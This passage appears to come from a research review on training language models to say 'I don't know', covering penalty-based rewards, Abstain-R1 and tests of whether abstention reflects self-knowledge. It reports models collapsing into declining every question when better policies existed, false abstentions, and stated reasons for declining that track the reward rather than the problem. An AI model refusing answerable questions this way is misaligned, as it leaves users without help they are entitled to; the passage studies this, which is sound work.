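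Something close to this happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions. With λ at 10, the model declined 99.6% of them. Of the versions trained with smaller penalties, the most selective was right on only 87% of the questions it answered, below the 91% threshold, so declining almost everything was a sensible response to the reward.

A model can also learn to decline everything when that isn't the best policy. The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles where the model has to work out which inhabitants of an island always lie and which always tell the truth. With the penalty λ set to 20, it learned to decline every puzzle. A much better policy existed, since the version trained with λ at 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with λ at 20.

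The arithmetic suggests how training can miss it. A model that answers every puzzle and gets 84% right earns an average of 0.84 − 20 × 0.16 = −2.36 points per puzzle, while declining earns 0. Until the model learns which answers to trust, it does much better by declining everything. Once it declines on every attempt at a puzzle, all the attempts earn 0, and training has no better reply to reinforce. The version with λ at 10 nearly got stuck this way. It declined 97% of the easier puzzles at one point, but later recovered and declined only about 10%. Moon cites research by Che and colleagues on models that collapse into constant abstention like this.

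### What the penalties bought

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, with a separate version for each penalty. The version trained with no penalty almost never declines a problem, so the researchers used it to check whether the other versions' abstentions were justified. They looked at how well it did on the problems each of the others declined.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | No-penalty version's accuracy on declined problems |
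|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |

With λ at 1, the model gave up about one right answer in 100 and nearly halved its errors. With λ at 10, about 75% of its abstentions were probably false. That is still below the 91% threshold, so as a group the abstentions followed the rule. The last column is only an estimate of what each version could have solved, because a different version did the solving.

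These decisions to answer or decline were better than most of those in earlier sections. If a problem counts as known when the no-penalty version solves it, the decisions have an AUROC of about 0.66 with λ at 1 and 0.73 with λ at 10. GPT-4o scored 0.55 and Trust-Align 3B scored 0.57, though on different tasks.

At high penalties, training the model to decide whether to answer also worked better than training it to state its confidence and accepting only answers above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 91%, the confidence method got 43% of the problems right and 2.6% wrong, compared with 63% and 2.8% for Reinforced Hesitation. At low penalties, the two methods were about equal.

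A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states. The researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty and including it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points between the separate versions, and it behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

### The same words for solvable and unsolved problems

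On the island puzzles, the version trained with λ at 1 got 77.5% right and declined to answer 19.5%. When the researchers asked again each time it declined, up to 64 attempts per puzzle, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. Of the additional 19 puzzles per 100 that it answered, it got 15 right. Each puzzle has at least 32 possible solutions, so lucky guesses explain few of these correct answers. For this model, "I don't know" often meant that one attempt had failed and that it was worth asking again.

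The wording of an abstention didn't show whether the puzzle was worth a second attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions. In 59%, the model cited effort or time, as in "This is taking too long." In 23% it called the problem too hard, and in most of the rest it reported a contradiction or too many cases to check. The model gave similar reasons whether it was avoiding a likely error or giving up on a puzzle that versions with lower penalties often solved. In one case, the λ = 10 version followed the same reasoning as a version that solved the puzzle, but stopped just before the solution and wrote that it was stuck.

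The reasons given for declining also changed with the penalty. Versions trained with low penalties mostly mentioned time or effort, while the λ = 10 version more often mentioned the puzzle's difficulty. But a version with a stricter threshold also declines easier puzzles, so its claims of difficulty are probably less justified on average. This small sample suggests that the explanation partly reflects how training rewarded the model.

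### Training a model to object to the question

Reinforced Hesitation assumes that every question has an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of sound and faulty questions, and rewarded it for explaining what was missing. This comparison leaves out a smaller reward for correct formatting.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
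|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | −λ | 0 |
| Abstain-R1, sound question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Abstain-R1, faulty question | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation |

The two methods give "I don't know" different meanings. Under Abstain-R1's rewards, a model that is sure a question is sound but has no idea of the answer should guess, because a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstaining loses a point. The rewards therefore train the model to say "I don't know" when the question is faulty rather than when it lacks the answer.

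After training, the model declined 68.1% of the faulty questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the fault in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. The share of sound questions it declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, but it reached 36.2% when training didn't penalize declining them. On a benchmark the model hadn't trained on, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

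Learning to object to faulty questions hurt the model's performance on sound ones more than the before-and-after comparison suggests. A version trained without any faulty questions got 67.5% of the sound ones right and declined 0.5%, while the full version got 57.2% right and declined 20.4%. The training therefore added about 20 abstentions per 100 sound questions and removed about 10 right answers. If the other answers stayed the same, roughly half of the extra abstentions were on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

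If half of all questions were faulty, 77% of the model's abstentions would be on faulty questions, compared with 27% if one in ten were faulty.

### Its own knowledge, or a sense of difficulty?

A model could learn to decline questions that are hard for most models without any access to what it knows itself, much like a probe that detects obscurity. It would then wrongly say it doesn't know whenever it knew something that models like it usually don't.

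Moon tested for this in OLMo 3 7B, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. For each question, Moon estimated the model's chance of being right from its recalibrated P(True), then trained the model to answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold stated in the prompt, which was 50% or 90% during training. As a control, Moon trained another copy to answer the same number of questions at each threshold, but chose those questions using a different model's estimates.

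The copy trained on the other model's estimates did about as well. The first copy beat a rule based on superficial features, such as the subject's popularity, but it also did not beat a rule based on how often other models got each question right. Moon therefore describes what this copy learned as a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge.

The training had other problems that limit what can be concluded from this result. At the 90% threshold, OLMo was trained to answer in only 3.3% of the examples, so it mostly learned to decline when the threshold was high. At an unseen threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of the questions and declined about 95% of those for which its estimated chance of being right had been above 75%. At 30%, it answered 17%, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. A copy trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently, but still answered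 only 5% at 75%. The model answered so few questions at the higher thresholds that there was little room for its own labels to prove better.

The abstentions did not reflect lost knowledge. When told never to abstain, the trained model got slightly more questions right than before training.

How often the trained model answered also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to over 93%. Before training, the same line raised the share from 38% to 97%, so training hadn't removed the model's tendency to answer when asked to be brief. A request for a short reply doesn't indicate what the model knows or how serious an error would be.

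Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did better when trained on its own estimates than on another model's. The gap was 0.020 on Moon's scoring scale, too large to be easily explained by chance. At the 75% threshold, which was not used in training, the trained model also scored better than it would have by declining every question, which the original model had not. Qwen's training data had many more examples of answering at the 90% threshold (29%), which may explain the different result. But Moon trained this model only once and tested it on 500 questions. Moon had also decided in advance to count the results as self-knowledge only if both models did better with their own estimates.

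The other experiments in this section can't show whether a model's statement reflects its own knowledge. An and colleagues' probe might detect only that a subject is obscure. Mohamadi and colleagues' models declined more of the puzzles that are hard for any solver, so they may have been responding only to difficulty.

### What a convincing test would need

A high score for abstention doesn't show that a model has learned to report its own knowledge. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, with 500 in common, and the first is trained to answer exactly the questions that the second can answer. It will decline 400 questions, 300 of which it can't answer, so 75% of its abstentions will be correct. The AUROC of its choices will be 0.79, higher than for any of the models compared above, even though its training contained no information about which questions it could answer itself.

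Its mistakes would all be on the 200 questions that only one of the models can answer. It would decline the 100 that only it knows and try to answer the 100 that only the other knows. A test of self-knowledge should therefore focus on such questions, using models of similar ability that know different things. Each model should decline the questions it can't answer, and training on its own labels should work better than training on the other's, as in Moon's control. The researchers would also have to run a forced-answer test on the trained model, several times per question, because training can change what it knows and a single attempt is unreliable in borderline cases.

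Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing what the model knows after it has learned to abstain. They could invent 200 people and teach the model the birthplaces of half and the employers of the other half, without any further training on when to decline, then ask for all 200 birthplaces. The names would be equally familiar and the questions equally obscure, so the model could not use familiarity or general difficulty to decide which to answer. If it gave the birthplaces it had learned and declined the others, its abstentions would depend on whether it had the fact, which is the grounding that Lindsey requires of a self-report. The pattern would also have to hold when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for a short reply.
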